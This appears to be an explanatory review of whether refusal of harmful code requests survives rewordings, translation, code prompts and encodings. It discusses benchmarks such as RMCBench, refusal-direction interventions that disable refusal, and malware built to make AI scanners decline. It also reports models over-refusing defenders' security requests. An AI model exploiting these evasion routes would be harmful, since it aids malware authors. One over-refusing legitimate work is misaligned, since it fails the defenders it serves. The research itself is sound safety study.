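# Does refusal of harmful code requests generalize across languages and obfuscations?

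## Refusal training and the forms a request can take

Large language models are programs that produce text, including computer code. The companies that offer these models train them to decline some requests, such as harmful code requests, which are requests for working software meant to damage, spy on or take over systems without permission. Developers teach this mostly with examples in English and in familiar wording, but a user can ask for the same program in Hausa or German, in a paragraph or in a half-written file. Researchers call the way someone writes a request its surface form, as distinct from its content. If a model refuses a request in only one surface form, the refusal gives little protection and may still turn away people with legitimate work to do.

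### How a model learns to refuse

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make each token that came next in the text (a word or a fragment of one) slightly more probable. Nothing at this stage marks a request as off limits, so a freshly pretrained model will continue a text about malicious software as readily as it would continue a recipe.

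Most companies keep their training data secret, but the Allen Institute for AI published the full training recipe for its Olmo 3 models, which makes them a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining text, of which 76.1% comes from web pages, 13.6% from academic documents and 6.89% from code on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The team used a language classifier to keep only the web pages that contained English. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the later stages, which turn the raw model into an assistant, at 45 billion tokens, under 1% of the pretraining total. Safety training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones, is a small share of those 45 billion tokens.

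It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects requests, pairs each with a model answer, and trains the network to imitate the answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) writes the quantity that training minimizes as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big], \qquad D = D_{\text{general}} \cup D_{\text{safe}}$$

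Here x is a request, y the answer to imitate, and π the probability that the model with weights θ gives to each token of that answer, given the request and the tokens before it. The data D mixes ordinary exchanges with a safety set in which every harmful request is paired with a refusal. No term in the formula represents harm. The model learns to refuse because a refusal is the answer to imitate for one group of requests. It could recognize those requests by what they ask for or by the words they contain, and most of the disagreement about generalization arises because the formula does not determine which.

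*Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites earlier experiments in which a training mix with about 5% refusal pairs was often enough for a model to answer about 95% of toxic prompts safely. Olmo 3 uses a similar proportion. In the fine-tuning mix for its smaller reasoning model, about 90,000 of 2.27 million prompts (4%) come from safety collections. These collections cover harms of every kind, not only malware, and ordinary coding prompts outnumber the safety prompts by more than seven to one.

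Preference tuning often follows. The developer supplies a better and a worse answer to each request, and training makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Olmo 3 used 200,000 such pairs, about 12,000 of them on safety prompts. A strong model wrote the better answer in every pair and a much weaker model wrote the worse one, so the model being trained learns about refusing only indirectly, if at all.

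The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a program that checks a sum or another language model with a list of criteria. Olmo's prompts for this stage cover mathematics, coding, following instructions and general chat, but not safety. The larger model's safety score still rose from 68.8 to 83.6 when the team ran the stage for longer, so training aimed at other things can evidently change refusals too. Other developers train refusals directly. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI argued in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* for training on the safety of the answer instead of on a judgement about the request. The training method can also affect how a model computes a refusal. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*,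 applied three kinds of safety training to three models and found that the method, as well as the data, changed this computation in each model.

Refusal training relies heavily on English. W3Techs (2026) found English on 49.7% of websites in June 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.1% and German at 6.0%. Languages with little text available for training are called low-resource languages, and safety data for them is even scarcer. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and found that developers had designed most safety methods and tests for English and a few other high-resource languages.

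Trained refusal is also only one of the safeguards in a commercial product. OpenAI describes its safeguards as trained refusals, system-wide classifiers, and detection of abuse after the fact. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, that have identical weights but different safeguards. An outside tester of such a product may record a classifier's block as the model's refusal. Research on generalization mostly uses models whose weights anyone can download, partly because any refusal then comes from the model alone.

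### Five changes of form

A user might ask for a Python program that renames photographs by the date they were taken. The user can change the form of this harmless request in at least five ways.

- Human language: the user asks in Swahili instead of English.
- Programming language: the user wants the program in Rust instead of Python.
- Prose versus code: instead of describing the program, the user pastes in an unfinished function with a descriptive name and asks the model to complete it.
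- Encoding: the user transcribes the sentence into some other notation, which a reader who knows the scheme can turn back into the original.
- Rewording: the user asks for a tool that puts pictures in order of the day they show, and never uses the words "rename" or "date".

Each of these is a meaning-preserving rewrite if it leaves what the user asks for unchanged. A bad translation fails this condition, as does a good translation that changes the details of the request. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) translated harmful requests into dozens of languages, then made a second set that replaced generic groups, places and events with local ones. The second set is a fair test of safety, but its requests no longer ask for quite the same thing. Changing the requested programming language from Python to Rust is a borderline case because the user wants different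 code back. It counts as meaning-preserving only if the program's behavior is what matters.

Comparisons between prose and code can also confuse the form of a request with what it asks for. A user who asks how a photo renamer works wants an explanation, not the tool itself. Test sets for malicious code have often mixed these two kinds of request. Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, had five language models sort 3,133 prompts from four public collections into requests for executable code and requests for knowledge. The models agreed closely (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.876, where 1 is perfect agreement), so careful labelling can separate the two. A test that compares a refused request for code with an answered request for an explanation can't show whether form affects refusal, because the two requests ask for different things.

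### Refusal rate, generalization gap and selectivity

For any set of requests S, the refusal rate R(S) is the number the model declines divided by the number in the set. The share it answers, 1 − R(S), is the compliance rate. Let H be a set of harmful requests and t a meaning-preserving rewrite, so that t(H) is the same set in its new form. The generalization gap is then

$$R(H) - R(t(H))$$

A positive gap means that refusal weakens under the rewrite. Nothing forces it to be positive. Neuwinger and colleagues tested models on 200 requests covering many kinds of harm, in English and in translation. Olmo-3.1-32B went from unsafe answers to 0% of the English requests to 13.7% on average in translation, while Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, went the other way, from 13.0% to 5.3%. (An unsafe answer is a narrower thing than a non-refusal, since a garbled or evasive reply is neither a refusal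 nor any use to an attacker. Studies that count one are not directly comparable with studies that count the other.)

The gap takes no account of harmless requests, which is why a second measure is necessary. If N is a set of harmless requests, ideally ones that resemble the harmful set in topic and vocabulary, refusal selectivity is

$$R(H) - R(N)$$

It is 1 for a model that refuses every harmful request and no others, and 0 for a model that cannot distinguish between the two sets.

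In an invented example, a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests in their original form and 60 after a rewrite, while its refusals of 100 harmless requests go from 5 to 4. The generalization gap is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, or 30 points. The same change looks worse as compliance, because the number of harmful requests the model answers quadruples from 10 to 40. Selectivity falls from 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 to 0.60 − 0.04 = 0.56. With only 100 requests in each set, the 95% margin around the 30-point gap is about 11 points either way if the two harmful runs are treated as separate samples, and the change from 5 harmless refusals to 4 could easily be chance.

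Two more invented models show what the harmless requests add.

| Invented model | Harmful refused, before → after | Harmless refused, before → after | Generalization gap | Selectivity, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 → 60 | 5 → 4 | 30 points | 85 → 56 |
| B | 90 → 60 | 50 → 20 | 30 points | 40 → 40 |
| C | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 0 points | 0 → 0 |

Models A and B have the same gap on harmful requests but different problems. After the rewrite, model A lost much of its ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Model B was already poor at this and got no worse; it only refused both kinds less often. Model C has no generalization gap but is useless. The fall in selectivity equals the gap on harmful requests minus the gap on harmless ones, which is 30 − 1 = 29 points for A and 30 − 30 = 0 for B. To compute it, a tester has to put the harmless requests through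 the rewrite too.

In security work, over-refusal (declining harmless requests) affects defenders most because they routinely ask about attacks. Young and Moody argue that research, teaching and the repair of vulnerabilities all depend on open discussion of how attacks work. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one cyber evaluation, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra might also refuse legitimate security requests. Without a matching figure for harmless requests, we can't tell how much of the increase reflects better judgement and how much reflects general reluctance. Anthropic reported on both kinds of request for Claude Sonnet 5, which refused malicious requests in the company's coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more.

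Neuwinger and colleagues measured the same trade-off during training. They wrote a harmless counterpart to each harmful request by keeping the sentence frame and replacing the dangerous content. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on refusals and harmless answers in many languages. Unsafe answers fell from 21.5% to 4.3%, but refusals of the harmless counterparts rose from 2.7% to 28.4%. Preference tuning then lowered these figures to 2.9% and 19.8%. If every answer that the judge did not mark unsafe counts as a refusal, which is a generous assumption, the gap between refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests went from about 76 points to 67 and then to 77. The model therefore gave far fewer unsafe answers but became barely better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The true result is probably somewhat better, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the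 "harmless" labels, so some refusals of supposedly harmless requests may have been correct.

Over-refusal also varies with language. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) tested models before and after safety training on harmless prompts that sound alarming, in English and five other languages. Safety training reduced usefulness more in most of the other languages than in English, and in a substantial portion of the cases this loss came with weaker protection. An English over-refusal figure therefore cannot substitute for R(t(N)) when t is a translation.

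### Malware and insecure code

The term "code security" often also covers a separate problem, in which a model responds to an innocent request with insecure code. For example, someone might ask for a small website where friends can share recipes, and the model might write one that stores every visitor's password as plain text. Refusing would be the wrong response, since the user needs a more secure program. When the purpose of the request is itself harmful, however, improving the code would make the harm worse.

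The generalization gap concerns only refusal, which needs a different test from insecure code. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) draws this distinction in its review of malicious-code test sets. A refusal test sends malicious requests and records whether the model declines. A test for insecure code sends everyday programming tasks and inspects the code for exploitable flaws. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other, and a good score for secure code is no evidence that the model will refuse requests for malware in any language or format.

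### Three views of what refusal rests on

One view is that refusal depends on a request's wording, so a request in an unfamiliar form gets past it. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) supports this view, finding that boilerplate refusals in the training data push models towards superficial cues. Another view is that refusal depends on a concept of harm that a model shares across languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) partly supports this view, finding that an internal direction extracted from English prompts also affects refusal in Belarusian. A third view, which doesn't depend on how models work internally, is that no check on requests can be complete because the same request has endlessly many equivalent forms.

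## The view that refusal follows the wording of a request

No set of safety prompts can cover as many forms of text as pretraining does. Researchers who think that refusal follows wording argue that a model may therefore have learned to help in forms where it never learned to decline.

### Broad pretraining, narrow safety training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls this problem mismatched generalization. It arises when a request falls outside what a model's safety training covered but within what its pretraining covered. If a user asks for the photo renamer in Swahili, a model pretrained on both Swahili and Python can probably write it, even if no training example combined them, because skills learned from trillions of tokens carry over to new combinations. It is less clear that refusal carries over as well, because the model learns it from far less data. If the skills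 carry over but refusal does not, the model will answer harmful requests.

Wei and colleagues put this forward as a hypothesis. They also expected that larger models might do worse unless developers extend safety training to match, since more pretraining adds forms that a model can handle. That exception could matter a good deal, because *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) found that one kind of safety training did carry over to equivalent wordings. The hypothesis leaves open what a model learns from its safety data, if not the idea of harm.

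In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) propose that models come to associate harmless wording with refusal because training pairs the whole of a harmful request with a refusal. Such a request usually contains a lot of harmless wording, such as "can you help me" or the mention of a video or a document. They call these harmless parts refusal triggers.

To isolate the harmless parts of harmful requests, the team had GPT-4o remove the harm from each harmful training request and keep the rest. For example, a request about stealing papers from an office filing cabinet became one about getting them out legally. The team then took a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused after earlier tuning and trained it again, giving refusals a fifth of the weight and harmless answers the rest. This training raised its refusal rate on the stripped requests from 3.6% to 71.4%. GPT-4o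 also rewrote the stripped requests at increasing distances from the original. The retrained Llama 3 refused 70.6% of close paraphrases, 64.3% of looser ones, and 45.4% of versions that dropped several of the original details.

Refusal evidently spread to harmless requests that resembled the training data, and the resemblance involved more than vocabulary. Close paraphrases, which change the words but keep the details, barely affected the refusal rate, but it fell when the details were removed.

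The remedy the team tried is better evidence for the wording view. When the harmless part of the training data consisted of about 22,000 instructions from Alpaca, a general collection, the retrained Llama 3 refused 95.8% of the school maths problems in one test set and 99.1% of the database requests in another. When the team instead used 248 harmless requests modelled on the refusal triggers, those rates dropped to 1.0% and 5.4%, though the rate of answers to harmful requests rose from 1.4% to 8.0% on one test set. A model that had learned to recognize harm would not have needed the 248 examples to answer harmless maths problems. Its refusals apparently depended on whatever features separated the refused requests from the answered ones in its training mix, and with Alpaca in the mix, those included features other than harm.

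### Malicious keywords, plain descriptions and code

The best-known evidence on harmful code requests comes from Chen, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *RMCBench*. The models they tested are now outdated, but later work still cites their figures for the effect of a keyword, so it helps to know how they got them.

The team searched GitHub for malware, kept 392 popular repositories, and had ChatGPT-3.5 summarize what the code did. Two team members corrected the summaries and removed duplicates, which left 182 prose requests. They also listed 83 malicious keywords, some naming a kind of program ("virus") and others an act ("destroy"). The 80 requests that contained a listed word became Level 1, and the other 102, which described what the program should do without using one, became Level 2. Level 3 consisted of another 100 prompts that surrounded Level 2 requests with text meant to defeat safeguards.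 The last 191 prompts contained malicious code in one of nine programming languages, with a request to fill a gap in the code (100 prompts) or translate it into another programming language (91).

Chen and colleagues sent all 473 prompts to 11 models, two from OpenAI and nine with downloadable weights and 7 to 13 billion parameters. ChatGPT-4 sorted the 5,203 responses. It marked a response GOOD if the model refused the harmful part, BAD if the model supplied the code or guidance towards it, and UNCLEAR if the output was empty, garbled or irrelevant. The refusal rate is the share marked GOOD. Two team members checked 269 labels by hand and agreed with 237. Most of the disagreements were over responses that they judged UNCLEAR and ChatGPT-4 had marked BAD. ChatGPT-4 also counted 65 refusals in this sample, while the team members counted 60, so the published refusal rates are probably a little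 high.

| Prompts in RMCBench | Number | Average of 11 models | ChatGPT-4 | Llama-2-13B | MPT-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose with a malicious keyword (Level 1) | 80 | 60.80% | 75.00% | 88.75% | 75.00% |
| Prose describing the function (Level 2) | 102 | 28.43% | 35.29% | 69.61% | 36.27% |
| Prose with text meant to defeat safeguards (Level 3) | 100 | 36.18% | 56.00% | 52.00% | 28.00% |
| All prose | 282 | 40.36% | 53.90% | 68.79% | 44.33% |
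| Code to complete | 100 | 15.36% | 13.00% | 28.00% | 38.00% |
| Code to translate | 91 | 7.29% | 4.40% | 9.89% | 28.57% |
| All code | 191 | 11.52% | 8.90% | 19.37% | 33.51% |
| Everything | 473 | 28.71% | 35.73% | 48.84% | 39.96% |

All 11 models refused less often at Level 2 than at Level 1. Three of them (Zephyr-7B, Vicuna-7B and Tulu-2-13B) seldom refused anything, which lowers the average at both levels. Across the other eight, the average refusal rate fell from about 78% to about 37%. The rate for CodeLlama-13B, a model specialized for programming, fell the most, from 78.75% to 18.63%. On its face, this supports the wording view, because more than half of the eight models' refusals disappeared when requests described the same sort of program without the alarming words.

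The drop in refusals from prose to code also fits mismatched generalization. Chen and colleagues point out that the preference data commonly used to align models is almost entirely natural language, so a model could easily be released without ever having seen a refusal to complete malware. The comparison is loose, however, because the code prompts ask for different things. For completion, the model had to fill a gap averaging 3.8 lines, and the judge was instructed to count any completion as BAD, even if the added lines were harmless on their own. For translation, the user already has the whole program. Results also varied by model. ChatGPT-4 refused six times as often in prose as in code, while MPT-7B refused to complete code slightly more often than it refused Level 2 descriptions. RedCode, another test from 2024, found that models rejected risky requests less often in prose than in code.

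Refusal rates ranged from 15.82% for Python to zero for Bash, a language for giving commands to an operating system, with Go at 4.33%. Chen and colleagues suggest that models understand Python better because they have seen more of it, and so recognize malicious Python more easily. That is possible, but the programs also differ between languages, and the kinds of malware may too. The kind of malware clearly made a difference, since the models refused only 13.99% of phishing requests and did best on code that exploits vulnerabilities. A tester would need the same program written in each language to isolate the effect of the language.

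Another published finding, that refusals decline as the input gets longer, doesn't follow from the reported numbers. For code completion, the figures for successive length bands are 65.68%, 24.26%, 5.92%, 2.37%, 1.78% and zero. They add up to 100%, as do the figures for translation, so they must be shares of all refusals, not refusal rates within each band. Short prompts may account for most of the refusals only because most prompts were short.

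RMCBench also allows a rough check on the expectation that larger models would do worse. Between Level 1 and Level 2, refusal rates fell less for the larger models, by 19 points for Llama-2-13B against 39 for Llama-2-7B, and by 40 for ChatGPT-4 against 47 for ChatGPT-3.5. Between prose and code, they fell more for the larger models, by 49 points against 43 in the Llama pair and 45 against 27 in the ChatGPT pair. This could be because developers improved their safety data for prose and neglected code. But the larger models also refused more prose requests to begin with, so their rates had further to fall, and two pairs of models are weak evidence at most.

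Young and Moody report that Saha and colleagues reused all 182 requests from Levels 1 and 2 in 2025 to test coding agents, which are models that can run programs and edit files. Agents built on seven newer models accepted 61% of the requests, while the original 11 models had failed to refuse about 57%. There is no evidence here that models had become more likely to refuse after a year of progress, although Young and Moody warn against comparing refusal rates between studies that label responses differently.

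### Defenders who use attackers' vocabulary

If alarming words cause refusals, they should do so in harmless requests too. The XSTest paper, which introduced a set of safe prompts that sound unsafe, called this pattern lexical overfitting. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) explained the term as sensitivity to certain words instead of meaning, and found a similar sensitivity when AI agents analysed documents.

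For *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues collected 2,390 single-turn conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a sanctioned event in which student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender, so a model that could tell attack from defence should have refused none of them. The three models tested, all from 2024, refused 12.2% overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%.

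Campbell and colleagues then searched the requests for 11 words that attackers and defenders both use, such as "exploit" and "payload". The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained one of these words and 11.2% of the rest. They also refused more often when a student said the work was authorized, 21.8% of the time against 11.6% without such a statement. When a request contained both an authorization statement and a listed word, the rate reached 50.0%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may mark the request as sensitive, or that models may have learned to distrust such claims because people often make them falsely. In either case, the model would be reacting to a kind of phrase that tended to accompany harmful requests in its training, which is roughly what one would expect from Xue and colleagues' account.

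In RMCBench, models complied with harmful requests that lacked alarming words, while in this study, models refused harmless requests that contained them. Together, these results are the strongest evidence for the wording view, because a model that was merely too lenient or too strict would produce only one of them.

The 2.72 ratio is weaker evidence for this view than it looks. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups of requests as semantically equivalent, but they sorted existing requests with a word list rather than matching them in pairs, so requests with the listed words may also have asked for riskier things. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) cautions that the ratio does not identify the cause of any single refusal or hold beyond this one setting. The listed words were also rare. The refusal rate was 30.5% for requests with them, 11.2% for requests without them, and 12.2% overall,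 so only about 5% of the requests can have contained one, and roughly 250 of the 291 refusals must have been for requests without any.

The team's method of counting refusals adds to the doubt. A program marked a response as a refusal if it contained any of a set of phrases, including "potentially malicious", which might well appear in a helpful answer about inspecting a suspicious file. In a hand check of 200 responses, the program counted 50% as refusals, while a majority vote of three human readers counted 35%. This may help explain the odd result that system hardening, the routine work of tightening a computer's settings, had the highest refusal rate of any task (43.8%). Malware analysis came next at 34.3%, and log analysis had no refusals.

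Campbell and colleagues moved away from a simple keyword account after trying to predict which requests the models would refuse. They scored each prediction method by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The listed words and authorization statements together scored 0.572, while embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar content close together, scored 0.827. Refused requests also clustered, with refusals making up 32.7% of their nearest neighbours but only 12.3% of the nearest neighbours of answered requests. The team concluded that models refuse requests that are close in meaning to harmful content, and that single words matter because they move a request closer to it.

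That conclusion may be right, but the low score for keywords does little to support it. On the study's own figures, about 13% of refused requests contained a listed word and about 4% of answered ones did. A yes-or-no signal with those frequencies has an AUC of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + 0.13 - 0.04) \approx 0.55$$

however strongly the word affects the requests that contain it. A rare cause can't predict most cases. Embeddings, for their part, reflect vocabulary and style as well as meaning, so their high score is compatible with either view.

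The models in that study are two years old, but the problem persists in newer ones. In November 2026, *CyberDualEval*, a test with 430 tasks built on known vulnerabilities, found that leading models still helped inconsistently with defensive work and differed in how much a user's stated context affected their responses. Three models with downloadable weights rarely refused any request, safe or unsafe.

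Some attackers now count on over-refusal. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) and ESET's *GuardBreaker* both describe malware with irrelevant text inserted to make AI scanners decline to analyze the file. This worked on some of the systems Cohen tried, but in those cases a separate safety layer stopped the analysis after the model itself had begun to identify the malware.

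### Requests with an innocent reason attached

A harmful request can also come with a cover story. Chua (2025), in *Running in CIRCLE?*, tested this on models that run the code they write. The prompts in the CIRCLE test set are requests for programs that would use up the processor time, memory or disk space of the machine running them. Sixty prompts are "direct", which Chua describes as explicitly malicious. Another 60 are "indirect" and give an ordinary-sounding reason for the request. Each indirect prompt has 20 versions, for a total of 1,200.

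Seven models from OpenAI and Google refused between 0.5% (GPT-4.1) and 7.1% (o4-mini) of the 1,260 prompts. These refusal rates don't support Chua's conclusion, repeated in Young and Moody's review, that the indirect prompts substantially weakened the models' defences. o4-mini refused 7.4% of the indirect prompts and 7.1% of all prompts, so it can have refused at most one or two of the 60 direct ones. If anything, the innocent reason made this model more likely to refuse, as the authorization statements did in the defence competition.

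Chua instead bases the conclusion on how often a program ran until the time limit cut it off. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, this happened on 29.3% of indirect prompts and 6.7% of direct ones. A program that hits the limit has used up resources, but the difference could come from the tasks, because the two sets of prompts ask for different calculations. The direct prompts are also less blatant than their label suggests. One that Chua prints asks for a repetitive calculation lasting a minute or two and mentions no harmful purpose. Because the wording of both sets shows so little malice and there are so few refusals to compare, CIRCLE provides little evidence for or against the view that refusal follows wording.

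### A keyword can be evidence of intent

RMCBench's 32-point gap between Level 1 and Level 2 remains the most direct support for the idea that refusal depends on keywords. But the two levels contain different requests, which may also differ in the programs they ask for and how dangerous those programs are, so the gap is not strictly a generalization gap.

Even with matched pairs, a fall in refusals would not prove that refusal depends only on certain words, since many descriptions of what a program does fit both harmful and harmless purposes. For example, a program that copies a folder to another computer every night could be a backup tool or a means of theft, depending on whether the folder's owner runs it.

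Suppose 10,000 people ask for such a program, of whom 200 want someone else's files and 9,800 want a backup. The word "steal" appears in 100 of the thieves' requests and in ten of the others, from people who worry that their laptop may be stolen. If a reader has only that word to go on, a request that contains it has a 91% chance of coming from a thief (100 in 110), and a request without it has a 1% chance (100 in 9,890). A reader who weighed these odds sensibly would refuse the requests that contain the word and answer the rest. A researcher who tested that reader only on the thieves' requests would see refusals drop from 100% to zero when the word was absent, and might conclude that the reader was matching keywords.

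RMCBench derives all its requests from real malware, so all of them are harmful, but a model receives only the text. Some of the Level 2 descriptions may be ambiguous in the same way as the backup program. A tester has to include the ten laptop owners' requests to distinguish a model that looks for words from one that judges purpose. Those requests contain the alarming word, but the rest of the sentence makes the harmless purpose plain, so a model that refuses them is reacting to the word.

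*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a study of how safeguards fail, made roughly this comparison with public prompts. It found refusal rates of 100% for harmful prompts with or without alarming words, 59% for harmless prompts with such words, and 8% for harmless prompts without them. Alarming words therefore lowered refusal selectivity, the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts, from 92 points to 41. These results support the wording view's prediction that alarming words lead to refusals of legitimate requests, but not its prediction that harmful requests are refused less often without such words.

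The harmful prompts in that comparison came from AdvBench, a 2023 collection covering many kinds of harm besides malware. Young and Moody note that safety-trained models refused nearly all of AdvBench from the start, which left little room for a difference to show. An AdvBench prompt can contain none of the words on a list and still state its purpose bluntly. RMCBench's descriptions leave more to infer, which may be why refusal rates stayed high on AdvBench and fell sharply on RMCBench.

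Rewriting the same request and resubmitting it would be a cleaner test. Campbell and colleagues had a model remove the authorization statements from requests and keep the technical content, and the refusal rate on those tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. However, they describe rewriting only the requests that the models had already refused, and refusals vary from one run to the next. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), for instance, found that GPT-5.4 refused legitimate security work in two or three runs out of five. Some refused requests would therefore be accepted on a second attempt even with the same wording. To measure the effect of the rewrite, a tester would also have to resubmit the originals unchanged and subtract the refusals that disappear by chance.

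## The view that refusal rests on a concept shared across languages

Translation changes almost every word of a request but often has little effect on refusal. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) sent 572 harmful prompts to Google's Gemma-2-9B in each of 14 languages. The model answered 0.4% of them in English, 1.4% in German and 2.6% in Russian. A model that only matched words would have had to learn which words signal harm in each language separately. Google may have included German and Russian in its safety data, however, so these rates can't show whether the model has one idea of harm shared across languages or a separate list of words for each. To find out, researchers have examined the numbers that a model computes as it processes a request.

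### Activations and shared concepts

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, which adjust it based on the surrounding tokens. These numbers are the model's activations. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 of them per token in each of its 32 layers. If we treat the numbers as coordinates, each request becomes a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and requests that the model processes in similar ways lie close together.

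Activations in a language model's middle layers seem to depend more on what a text means than on the language it is in. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) found that sentences with the same meaning in different languages have similar activations in these layers, and that this tendency extends to arithmetic and code. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to concepts, were active for smallness and oppositeness in all three languages. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

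If harm is one of these shared concepts, a model that learned to refuse in English should also refuse in any other language it understands well. It would use the same internal representation to write a program and to recognize what the program is for, so as it got better at writing in a language, it would also get better at refusing in it. Larger models should also refuse more reliably, because they share more concepts between languages, whereas Wei and colleagues expected that larger models might do worse.

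### How to measure a refusal direction

Let h(x) be the activations in a chosen layer at the end of request x. To find a refusal direction, a researcher averages the activations for a set H of harmful requests and a set N of harmless ones, subtracts one average from the other, and scales the result to length 1:

$$\mu_H = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x), \qquad \mu_N = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x), \qquad v = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_N \rVert}$$

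The direction v points from the average harmless request towards the average harmful one. Any request x then has a score, which measures how far along that direction it lies:

$$s(x) = h(x) \cdot v$$

Suppose a model has only two activations per request. Three harmful requests lie at (5, 2), (6, 4) and (7, 3), with an average of (6, 3). Three harmless ones lie at (1, 1), (2, −1) and (3, 0), with an average of (2, 0). The difference between the averages is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.8, 0.6). The harmful requests score 5.2, 7.2 and 7.4, and the harmless ones score 1.4, 1.0 and 2.4. The halfway mark between the two groups' average scores is 4.1. A new request for a program that renames photographs, at (2, 1), scores 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2, well on the harmless side.

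Suppose the same requests in German all lie (−3, 4) away from their English positions. The averages become (3, 7) and (−1, 4), but the difference between them is still (4, 3), so v is unchanged. The scores are unchanged too, because the shift adds 0.8 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 0 to each one. A model can therefore represent the language of a request and still use a single direction for harm.

In a language the model knows less well, the harmless average might stay at (2, 0) while the harmful average is only (3.6, 1.2). The difference, (1.6, 1.2), gives the same v, but the average harmful request now scores 3.6, below the halfway mark. If the model refused only requests above that mark, it would answer a typical harmful request in this language, even though its refusal direction is the same as in English.

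Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, reported such a direction in each of 13 openly available chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They calculated it from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Finding a direction proves little by itself, because any two sets of text have different average activations. The result was important because intervening on the direction made the models stop refusing harmful requests or start refusing harmless ones, depending on the intervention. One model refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

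The claim that refusal rests on a single direction now looks too strong. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals due to a missing ability or an unclear request. However, interventions on the different directions had similar effects, which the paper explains by a shared core with additions specific to each kind of refusal.

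### The same direction in 14 languages

Wang and colleagues built the PolyRefuse dataset by translating the English prompts from the 2024 work into 13 other languages with Google Translate. The languages use seven writing systems. To check the translations, they translated the harmful test prompts back into English and compared their meaning with the originals. Similarity ranged from 72 out of 100 for Yoruba to 91 for Dutch. They tested models from four families (Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2) and focused on one model from each of the last three.

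They calculated a separate refusal direction for each language and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for directions at right angles. The directions were nearly parallel, especially in the middle layers, where other research had found concepts shared across languages.

When the team then intervened on the English direction, refusal changed in the other languages as well. Directions taken from German, Chinese and Thai, three unrelated languages in three scripts, had much the same effect. Strengthening any one of the English, German or Thai directions also increased refusal, bringing the share of harmful prompts answered close to zero in most languages. This is the best evidence for the shared-concept view, because if a model had a separate refusal mechanism for each language, we would not expect a direction calculated from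 Thai prompts to affect refusals in German.

Yoruba was the exception, as its direction transferred poorly and strengthening the English direction only lowered Gemma's rate of answering harmful Yoruba prompts from 58% to 28%. The "safety-aligned" languages in the paper's title are those in which a model already refuses reliably. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* found that directions from Bashkir and Tajik, where its model rarely refused, had little reliable effect in any language.

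How Wang and colleagues selected prompts also limits what parallel directions can show. Before calculating the direction for a language, they dropped the harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse in that language. The result therefore shows that refusals, when they happen, have a similar internal form across languages, but not how often the model recognizes harm. They describe the refusal direction as downstream of that recognition.

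These results are also consistent with a form of the wording view. A good translation of a request that contains the word "steal" contains the German or Thai word for stealing, and a model probably represents all of these words in a similar way. It could refuse every version because of that shared idea, without judging the purpose of the whole request. PolyRefuse can't rule this out because its harmless prompts are ordinary instructions from Alpaca, which differ from the harmful ones in topic and vocabulary as well as in harm. Prompts from the laptop owners who worry about theft would make a better comparison. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) used harmless prompts of roughly that kind and found that an internal measure of harm trained on English was less accurate in lower-resource languages.

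### Weaker separation outside English

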